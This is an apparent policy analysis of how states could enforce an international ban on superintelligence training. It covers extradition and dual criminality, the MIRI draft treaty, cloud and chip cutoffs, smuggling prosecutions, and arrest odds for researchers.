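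A developer that trains a model on its own chips has no victim yet. A ban would prevent future harm, but experts disagree about how likely that harm is, and most governments want more AI development.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules in 20 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including the European Union, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. Only 22 percent of the provisions are legally binding. The prohibitions cover uses of AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so the authorities usually can't act until someone misuses a system. Outside the EU, none of the 20 legally requires developers to evaluate their models, so these jurisdictions are a long way from imprisoning anyone for training one.

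Even the stricter laws rely on fines. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single multiplications or additions). It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither law bans a training run because of its size or gives police grounds to arrest a researcher.

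### A researcher on holiday in Japan

In October 2026 Japan handed a suspected Qilin developer to Germany. Suppose Japanese police instead detain an AI researcher from the protecting state because a coalition member has charged him with taking part in a banned training run.

His work must have been a crime under the member's law when he did it. If he resigned before the ban took effect, he has committed no offence.

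The law must also cover work done abroad. Ransomware charges rest on damage in the country that brings them, but a training run may have done no damage there. The member would need another link, such as the researcher's nationality, or would have to argue that the run threatened its security. States already use the security argument against people who counterfeit their currency abroad. Some countries, including Britain, extradite a suspect for an alleged crime committed outside the requesting country only if their own law would also cover such conduct abroad.

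The Japanese court then considers dual criminality, or whether Japanese law would punish the researcher if he had done the same work in Japan. It would not, because Japan's 2025 AI law sets no penalties, so the request fails and he goes home.

Japan could change this result by passing its own law, but the law's compute threshold and penalty would matter. Extradition treaties commonly require that both countries punish the conduct with at least a year in prison. In the table, the researcher worked on a run of 3 × 10^24 operations, and the member seeking his extradition treats any run above 10^24 as a serious crime.

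| Law in the country he visits | Does the request pass the dual criminality test? |
|---|---|
| No limit on training | No, his work would be legal there |
| Limit of 10^24, enforced by fines | No, the penalty is too light |
| Limit of 10^24, enforced by prison | Yes |
| Limit of 10^25, enforced by prison | No, his run was below the limit |
| Prison for building systems with certain dangerous abilities | Only if the evidence shows that his project meets that definition |

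Coalition members could agree among themselves to drop the requirement that an act be a crime in both countries. EU countries have done this for 32 categories of crime, including computer crime. The researcher could still avoid arrest by staying out of coalition countries.

A researcher could also argue that the case against him is political. That argument failed for Vladislav Klyushin, but he was accused of making money from stolen information. A researcher charged over work his own government had asked him to do would have a stronger argument.

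### Crimes that prosecutors could charge today

Prosecutors can sometimes avoid a dual criminality problem by charging a more ordinary crime, as they did by accusing Meng Wanzhou of lying to a bank. Several existing crimes might apply to people around a banned AI project. One involves a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, which anyone with access can copy.

| Existing crime | Whom it could reach | Whom it would miss |
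|---|---|---|
| Export-control violations | Someone who ships restricted chips to the developer without a licence | Staff who use chips that the developer bought legally or made at home |
| Sanctions evasion | Someone who pays or supplies a developer under sanctions | Staff who deal only with people in the protecting state |
| Theft of trade secrets | An engineer who takes code or weights from a former employer | Staff who rely on their own work or published methods |
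| Hacking | Someone who breaks into a company's network to steal weights | The same |

In the United States, export-control violations and sanctions evasion can each bring up to 20 years in prison. But they are the hardest of the four to use for extradition, because the country the suspect is visiting may not restrict the same exports or have sanctioned the same people. Prosecutors would have to find a lie they could charge instead, perhaps one told to a chip seller about the real customer.

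Theft is easier to explain to a foreign court than banned AI training. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and software while he secretly worked with Chinese companies. Many other countries would treat such theft as a crime too.

Extradition law limits this approach. A country can normally try an extradited person only for the crimes named in the extradition, so if the United States had a researcher extradited for fraud, it could not then try him for training the model. None of these charges would apply to a developer that bought its chips legally, hired domestic graduates and stole nothing.

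### A proposed American crime

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would create a new offence. People who violate its bans or try to get around them would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare these penalties with the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. When Sanders announced the bill, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support it would get.

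Other countries would find the bill hard to copy because of its wording. As Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out, besides superintelligence itself, the bill bans any system with one of six traits that "could lead to" it, such as the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors say today's models can do that. The criminal penalties also apply to people who break the law recklessly, without intending to. A country whose companies depend on such models is unlikely to pass the same law, and without a similar one it could not extradite anyone for the American offence.

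Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI. Other countries might find that easier to accept. Prosecutors would still have trouble proving what a model can do, whereas they could prove the size of a training run from chip and electricity records. But a limit on size alone would miss some of the danger, because a developer could make dangerous progress by running models it already has. In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research.

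### What the proposed agreement requires

The most detailed plan for an international ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already put a worldwide cap on training into treaty form.

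Under the MIRI draft, members must ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the size at which California's law begins to apply, and any further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. By 2025, companies had already released models above the main limit, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

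Each member must prevent banned training within its jurisdiction. It must also penalise domestic researchers and organisations that carry out banned research, including work on making powerful AI cheaper to train, and must pass any laws needed to do so. The penalties must be proportionate and strong enough to deter, but they need not include prison. A member could comply by imposing only large fines, in which case its courts would probably have to refuse extradition.

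In their commentary, Scher and colleagues mention tougher options. They cite the fines and prison terms in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate development of superintelligence as a crime against humanity under the statute of the International Criminal Court. A weakness of the second idea is that neither the United States nor China has joined the court.

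Members of the agreement would not provide AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside it, and they must not fund, host, teach or supply banned research. MIRI's *Summary* explains that members don't have to act against non-members themselves, but must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by other members. One member could argue that another was impeding it by releasing a wanted researcher. But a judge would still need a national law that made the researcher's work a crime, which a general promise to assist doesn't provide.

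In a post about countries that refuse to join, MIRI goes further and argues that people who do banned research should risk arrest even if they move to such a country. The draft treaty has no article on arrest or extradition to bring this about, but it could borrow one from the Budapest Convention. The gap may well be an oversight, because an earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, says that its drafters were not well versed in international law and expected experts to revise it.

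Members would also have trouble keeping their laws the same. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. To keep banning equally capable models, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. If one member updated its law every year and another every two years, training runs between their two limits would be a crime in only one of the two states.

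The draft lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately for up to 30 days. Keeping a change longer requires approval from a council that initially consists of the United States and China. Although this process is fast enough to suit engineers, it creates a difficulty for criminal courts because researchers must be able to find out what is illegal before they do it. National laws could refer to a published international list, as many drug laws do.

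### Where arrests would come before force

The draft allows members to take "protective actions" if there is credible evidence that anyone is building, or is about to build, superintelligence in breach of the limits. These actions include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes. They must be necessary and proportionate, and members should use them only as a last resort. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as trade restrictions or sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

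This list is open-ended, so criminal charges, rewards and arrests would belong among the earlier measures even though the draft doesn't name them. But they conflict with visa bans, which the draft does name. A researcher who can't get a visa for a member country can't be arrested there, so members would have to avoid imposing visa bans on the people they most wanted to catch.

Arrests have a firmer legal basis than the use of force, because members would make them on their own soil. The draft bases the use of force on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and few international lawyers would call a training run an armed attack.

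But arrests are slow compared with the draft's deadlines. Members have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain themselves, while Klyushin's extradition took nine months. A government that thought superintelligence was a few months away could declare an emergency and skip the police measures.

### Putting pressure on non-members through trade

Scher and colleagues' proposal depends on the United States and China joining from the start. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a paper from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, proposes a coalition that could begin without either country. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. As a non-member's research became more dangerous, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions,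 broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

The members would impose each penalty together, so that any retaliation would fall on all of them. This is sensible, given that Canada faced China's retaliation over Meng's arrest largely alone.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. The population requirement is harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together easily meet the economic requirement but have less than a tenth of the world's people. They would also need India to join, or about four countries the size of Indonesia or Brazil.

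Trade pressure could also help with dual criminality if members made a matching criminal law a condition of trade. A separate Sanders bill, from March 2026, would restrict exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Those laws concern safety reviews and protections for workers and the environment, but the same condition could cover a training ban.

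There are two reasons for doubt. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that countries damage the legitimacy of all export controls when they use them unilaterally as a form of coercion. A coalition avoids part of this criticism, though the countries under pressure might not see much difference. Conjecture and ControlAI also concede in their paper that a superpower close to superintelligence might accept even complete isolation for a chance of total victory.

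### The dispute over binding non-members

No state has agreed to be bound by either proposal. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht sees no way that the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy, and thinks supporters of a ban have to explain how one could happen. Other sceptics point out that shortly after a public call for a ban in October 2025, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

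Scher and colleagues accept that the political will doesn't exist yet. MIRI replies that this is true of many policies until a crisis or a change in public opinion makes them possible, and suggests starting with smaller steps like secure communication channels between American and Chinese officials. Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that, under certain conditions, a moratorium is in a state's own interest. This answers the claim that states could never rationally agree, but it doesn't show that the conditions hold, and they depend heavily on whether leaders believe in the danger.

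A deeper objection is that a treaty binds only the states that accept it. A non-member breaks no promise by training a large model, yet under the MIRI draft it could face sabotage or air strikes for doing so. A member that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large groups of chips, and it remains exposed to protective actions after it leaves.

Supporters answer that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, so no country can treat it as a purely domestic matter. This is a strong argument if they are right about the danger, but their precedents are weaker. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and Iran had joined the treaty its opponents accused it of breaking.

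The objection about consent applies much less to export bans and arrests, because every country may decide what it sells and whom it arrests on its own territory. Even so, the coalition would be imprisoning people for work that was legal, and perhaps compulsory, where they did it, which is rarely true of ransomware suspects.

The ban might also be a mistake. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most of the others presumably saw a smaller risk. If the risk is very small, a ban lasting decades would delay medical and scientific advances and send people to prison for useful work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the lost benefits but argue that even a 10 percent risk of extinction is far above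 what governments accept from nuclear power or any other industry. A parliament deciding whether to pass a matching law would have to settle this argument, though an extradition judge would not.

Finally, a ban could favour the countries already ahead. Members could keep using existing models, the best of which are American and Chinese, while nobody could train a better one. The United States and China would also each have a veto over changes to the rules. The earlier draft shared power more widely, through a council of 15 members, ten of them elected.

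Supporters point out that the leaders would give up the most. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, and MIRI would offer poorer members technical help and access to the coalition's computing power. This is only a partial answer, because a freeze gives up future advances but preserves the current ranking of countries. The coalition would be more convincing if it prosecuted American and Chinese offenders first. A country like Japan could then more easily justify arresting a visitor on the coalition's behalf.

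## Cutting off an AI developer's computing power and services

A government can order companies subject to its laws not to sell chips to a foreign developer, rent it computers or repair its equipment. It can do this without getting anyone extradited, even if the developer's project is legal where it operates. The damage depends on what the developer still needs from abroad.

### What a ransomware group and an AI developer need

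The table compares a ransomware group with an AI developer that has its own data centre in the protecting state.

| Need | Ransomware group | AI developer | What outsiders can do to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few ordinary servers, rented in many countries | Thousands of specialised chips, often foreign, inside the haven | Chip companies and customs officers can stop them before delivery |
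| Buildings | None of its own | A data centre inside the haven | Nothing short of force |
| Electricity | Comes with the rented servers | Up to a city's worth, from the local grid or its own turbines | Refuse to sell it turbines and other equipment |
| Cloud accounts | Essential, often under false names | Useful if it is short of chips | The cloud company can close them |
| Replacement parts | Easy to buy anywhere | Chips, memory and network equipment from a few makers | The makers can refuse to supply or repair them |
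| Software | Its own program and other criminals' tools | The chip maker's software and free tools | Refuse updates, but not take back copies |
| Payments | Ransoms from abroad | Investors, sales or the state budget | Banks can block payments to foreign suppliers |
| Customers | Affiliates, and victims who pay | None until it has a product to sell | Ban the product in their own countries |
| Public websites | A leak site and negotiation pages | None for training | Police can seize them, with little effect |

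A ransomware group's victims and many of its servers are abroad, although the group can replace most of its equipment cheaply. An AI developer's equipment is expensive and hard to replace, but nearly all of it is inside the haven once it has been delivered.

Police hurt LockBit most by taking over its website and ruining its reputation. LockBit needed that reputation because victims had to believe its promises before they paid, and its affiliates could take their business to a rival. A training run doesn't depend on a website or a reputation, because it has no victims to convince and its work is done by employees.

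### A developer that rents computing power abroad

Even leading developers use chips that belong to someone else. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI owns the chips in the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but two other companies, Anthropic and Cursor, also use them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, AI chips made by the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI is a research group that bases such estimates on satellite images and public records.

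Suppose a developer in the haven rents 20,000 chips from a company in a coalition country. Its engineers log in from the haven to machines in the provider's building. The provider can close the account in minutes, and its government can force it to. Before the account is closed, police with a warrant can copy the disks, as they did with Hive's servers, and find out what the developer was training.

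A developer that loses 20,000 AI chips will struggle to find that many spare chips elsewhere, and a coalition could easily warn the few companies that have them. The developer might still find a provider in a country outside the coalition, but most of the large sites that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, so a coalition that included the United States would control much of the supply.

The provider first has to know who it is dealing with, which is harder when customers rent through intermediaries. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

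The provider also has to know what the customer is doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that data centres keep a register of what their chips do, and that inspectors rerun some of the work to check the register. They think training would be difficult to recognise from outside signs such as power use if the customer were trying to hide it. They focus mainly on governments inspecting each other, but a provider in a coalition country would be easier to supervise because inspectors could enter the building under local law.

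There seems to be no public case yet of a cloud company cutting off an AI developer for training a forbidden model. In principle, such a cutoff is the closest equivalent to a ransomware takedown, and it might work better because the developer would find it harder than a ransomware gang does to replace what it lost.

### A developer with its own chips in the haven

Police abroad might seize the developer's ".com" address and every server it rents outside the haven. Its product might go offline in some countries, and it would lose some sales. But if the developer owns its chips, the training run would continue, because the chips, the electricity and the training data are all in the haven.

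Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia, shows what such a site might look like, although no training ban applies to it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, uses up to 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. The chips are Huawei's own. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's, so it is small by American standards. But no American court or foreign landlord could seize or close it.

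Foreign companies can still refuse to service equipment they made. Nvidia told The Wire China that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products, and that building data centres from smuggled ones makes no technical or economic sense. But refusing repairs would reduce a developer's computing power only slowly. If 5 percent of its chips failed each year and it couldn't replace them, it would still have 95 percent after a year, and a training run lasts only weeks or months.

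Software also gives outsiders some influence, but mostly over developers' costs. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs compared with Nvidia's. It expects that for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them. Those who can't get them can train on Chinese chips at greater expense.

### Why a large project is easy to see and hard to seize

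Hive's servers were hard to find but easy to seize once the FBI had found them. A large data centre in a safe haven is visible in satellite photographs that anyone can buy, but foreign police can't go in to seize the computers.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the scale in November 2026.

| Data centre | Power available for computing | Planned |
|---|---|---|
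| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | – |

The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. A computing site on that scale needs cooling equipment that shows up in satellite images, and Epoch AI can use that equipment to estimate the site's power even when the owner discloses nothing. The estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

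Size also makes a project depend on its suppliers. Colossus 2 cost an estimated $35.8 billion, most of which would normally go on chips and supporting equipment. A buyer who wants a million chips has to order from the few companies that can make them, and those companies will notice an order that large.

Epoch AI warns that it has more trouble finding smaller data centres, those below 100 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Chips are easier to track because only a few companies make them. Scher and Thiergart also expect the size of any single building to become less informative as methods for training one model across several sites (distributed training) improve.

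### Checkpoints and copied weights

Timing matters more against an AI developer than against a ransomware group, because the developer can copy its work. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, and the software periodically saves a checkpoint with the current weights, the other numbers needed for the next step, and a record of how much of the data it has used. Developers do this because parts often break in a cluster of thousands of chips, and one fault could otherwise destroy weeks of work. After an interruption, they load the latest checkpoint and continue on the same chips or on others.

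Suppose a developer plans a 90-day training run on rented chips and saves a checkpoint every hour. On day 60 the provider cuts off access, and the developer needs 30 days to find more chips.

| What the developer has left | When it finishes |
|---|---|
| A recent checkpoint, and as many chips as before | Day 120 |
| A recent checkpoint, and half as many chips | Day 150 |
| No checkpoint, and as many chips as before | Day 180 |
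| A recent checkpoint, but no new chips | Never |

Taking the checkpoint as well as the chips delays the developer by another 60 days in this example. But this works only if police take every copy of the checkpoint, and they can't search for copies inside the haven. Keeping the developer from getting new chips is much more effective.

Once training is finished, a seizure achieves even less. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Police can deprive a criminal of his bitcoins by seizing them, but seizing one copy of the weights leaves every other copy working.

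Running the finished model also takes chips, but a handful of servers is usually enough for one copy. Cutting off the developer's computing power after training can therefore limit how many copies it runs and how many customers it serves. This helps somewhat if the danger comes from using the model on a huge scale, but it comes too late if even a few copies would be dangerous.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre and watching the centre closely. A provider in a coalition country could do this with a customer's model. A developer in the haven would control the security itself, so the approach would not work there unless the protecting state cooperated.

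### Stopping chips before delivery

Outside governments have the most power over imported chips before delivery, while they can still reach the seller, the goods and often the shipping company. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and its smuggling cases show how well such restrictions work in practice.

In December 2025 the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced the results of Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The Wire China reported that Hsu had agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from the computer maker Lenovo and lied to the company about who would use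 them.

The first shipment reached Hong Kong. In February 2025, Commerce Department agents in Atlanta stopped the first part of an order for 2,400 more chips. That May, after a tip, agents quietly removed other chips from a warehouse in New Jersey. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them and paid a $1 million ransom into a bank account that the government controlled.

Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and a judge was due to sentence him in February 2026. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty. The government seized more than $50 million in chips, other Nvidia products and cash, equal to roughly a third of the value of the chips involved.

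A much larger case became public in March 2026. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* accuses Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun of sending American servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Liaw co-founded the server maker Super Micro, which prosecutors have not charged. Prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of them went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. That is about ten times what the government seized in Operation Gatekeeper.

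Prosecutors say the men set out thousands of dummy servers for the manufacturer's inspectors to count after the real ones had gone to China, and later used some of the dummies to try to fool a government inspection. Prosecutors charged the three with conspiring to violate export controls and with two lesser conspiracies.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His sentencing is scheduled for September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is still at large in Taiwan. The servers that arrived in China are beyond the reach of American authorities, whatever the courts decide.

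New cases keep appearing. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced another arrest on 1 October 2026. The government also fines companies. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the government fined Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million worth to China. A fine of twice the value of the goods gives a large company a good reason to check its customers, though Fortune found that the smuggling hadn't stopped.

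### How much smuggling would matter

Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like the one in Operation Gatekeeper were unlikely to supply the hundreds of thousands of chips that a leading developer needs. That is reassuring if the aim is to keep a rival behind the leaders, but a ban is harder to enforce because its limit may be far below the computing power the leaders use. The limit in MIRI's draft treaty is 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in California's safety law.

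An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at best. If training achieves 40 percent of that, the time in seconds is

operations ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

| Computing power | H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips Hsu agreed to buy | 7,000 | 4 days | 14 months |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 | 9 hours | 5 weeks |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 40 minutes | 3 days |

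These rough figures assume that all the chips work on one model. Even so, one modest smuggling ring could supply enough chips to exceed MIRI's limit in less than a week. The chips would draw only about 10 megawatts, far below the size that Epoch AI finds easy to spot. A coalition with a limit that low would have to stop nearly all smuggling and also account for the chips already in the haven. With a limit of 10^26 or higher, it could tolerate missing a few thousand chips.

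Enforcement could improve. Commerce Department agents learned about the New Jersey warehouse from a tip, and Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, told The Wire China that a bill in Congress would encourage more people to report export violations. In November 2026 the department announced that advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need export licences unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States, according to EconoTimes. The rule's effect will depend largely on how strictly officials interpret that exception, given what CBS found about Chinese-owned companies in the United States.

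Chip makers might also keep some control over their chips after delivery. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips whose location can be verified by how quickly they respond to servers around the world, and secure processors that restrict which other chips an AI chip can work with. Both would have to resist tampering by a government with plenty of money and time. Most such methods need years of development, and a state protecting the developer could leave them out if it made its own chips.

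### When the haven makes its own chips

China can't yet make nearly as many AI chips as it wants, partly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese production grows. It also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly 3 times to 9 over the same period. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia an advantage in total computing power of roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. On these estimates, Huawei will catch up only slowly, and foreign suppliers will still matter.

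But their governments have to be willing to give up the sales. On the day American officials announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China, so many of the chips in the case were a kind China could soon buy legally. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

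The change of policy also caused trouble in court. A Houston judge in an Nvidia smuggling case ordered prosecutors to produce White House records on China policy, but withdrew the order in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). A coalition that sold chips to the haven one year and prosecuted smugglers the next could expect defence lawyers to request similar records.

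Even a strict embargo might come too late to enforce a ban that sets a fixed limit on computing. Huawei could remain a hundred times behind Nvidia and still have more than enough chips to exceed the limit, since Horinger alone could pass 10^26 operations in about five weeks, or ten if poor software halved its efficiency.

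## Using charges, arrests and rewards against an AI developer's staff

A coalition that can't reach the chips inside a haven may still be able to reach the people who use them. There are not many of these people. Scher and colleagues counted the names that six developers published with their models, which ranged from 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers in total. Far fewer could lead a project. David Luan, who ran an AI research lab at Amazon, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model.

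AI researchers are also easier to identify than hackers. Police took years to learn LockBitSupp's real name, while the paper on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 lists 199 authors. A developer could stop publishing names once a ban took effect, but its earlier papers would still be public.

### What researchers stand to lose

An AI researcher usually has a public career that an indictment could ruin, unlike most ransomware affiliates. If other countries would act on the charge, he could lose conference trips, foreign co-authors and any later job with a company in the coalition. Top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people, so foreign travel is a normal part of many attendees' work. A researcher who once studied or worked abroad may have savings or shares there that sanctions could freeze. If his parents or children live in a coalition country, he could see them only when they came to him.

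Nguyen's theory is that charges deter people who want prestige more than people who want money. If so, researchers would be better targets than ransomware gangs, though the evidence for the theory is thin. Scher and colleagues think most researchers want to obey the law and keep a respectable job. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that making the work a crime would cut the effort put into it to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls this figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

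That guess may be reasonable for a country that has joined the ban, where police can arrest researchers and investors would pull out, but we can learn little from it about a haven, where the researcher's own government wants the work done and may be paying for it.

### Why many would stay

An AI developer's staff could be very well paid. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed Meta had offered several OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A government that needed a few dozen experts could afford to pay them far more than they would lose if their foreign bank accounts were frozen.

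A ban would also weaken the career reasons for leaving a company in the haven. Companies in the coalition would have stopped the same research, so a specialist who turned down the haven's offer would have to give up the field. MIRI proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would also raise the pay a haven has to offer them. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work, is a precedent. But many of those researchers needed a new employer, while a company in the haven would be hiring AI specialists.

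Some researchers would stay in their jobs because of what they believe about superintelligence. They may think it will cure diseases, or that their country must have it before a rival does. Others may fear it but expect someone to build it anyway, which is a reason Elon Musk has given for taking part. A foreign indictment gives them no reason to change these beliefs, and a patriot may even be proud of being indicted. The state protecting them also removes the threat of prison for anyone who stays in the country.

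Charges should therefore deter people who have not yet committed, such as a foreign engineer considering an offer or a student with family in the coalition. They are much less likely to deter a senior researcher who already lives in the haven with his family.

### China's restrictions on travel by AI researchers

A protecting state can also decide whether its researchers can travel. China has begun to do this, although its aim is to keep technology and talent at home. No AI ban yet exists for its researchers to break. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. The report relied on anonymous sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it.

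New Chinese exit rules that took effect on 15 September let the government stop citizens from leaving if they break export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). People who do something illegal abroad can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, says in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will learn how far the rules reach only when officials apply them.

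Later that month Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), which summarises the report, adds that this is not a blanket ban and may not cover every restricted employee's family. Officials plan to add more people to the list. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), they had become more worried about losing talent after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later made Meta undo.

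Restrictions like these would protect a developer's staff from arrest abroad and place almost no burden on the state. They would also weaken the coalition's threat, because a researcher who already can't attend foreign conferences loses little when a foreign court charges him. But they may give young specialists a reason to leave China early. Bloomberg suggested that those with global ambitions might have to choose between staying in China and leaving at the start of their careers. The coalition could offer them visas and jobs, which would be easier than trying to arrest them ten years later.

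### The chance of arresting someone from a team

Suppose the haven lets its researchers travel, and each faces a 10 percent yearly risk of arrest, a figure invented for illustration. If 50 people travel independently, the chance of at least one arrest within six months is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93 percent.

| Team | Yearly risk for each person | Chance of at least one arrest in six months | Expected number of arrests |
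|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 10% | 41% | 0.5 |
| 50 people | 10% | 93% | 2.6 |
| 50 people | 2% | 40% | 0.5 |
| 150 people | 2% | 78% | 1.5 |

The 2 percent rows may be more realistic, because police have caught roughly 2 percent of publicly charged state-linked hackers per year.

Even with the higher risk, police would expect to catch only two or three of the 50, leaving 47 or 48 at work. Those they catch may also be easy to replace. If five of the 50 are very hard to replace, the chance of arresting at least one of them within six months is only 23 percent.

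The first arrest would also lead the others to cancel their trips, or the state to cancel them. If 50 people each had a 10 percent chance of being arrested in a year, there would be an even chance of a first arrest within seven weeks. If all travel then stopped, the expected number of arrests in six months would fall from 2.6 to 0.9.

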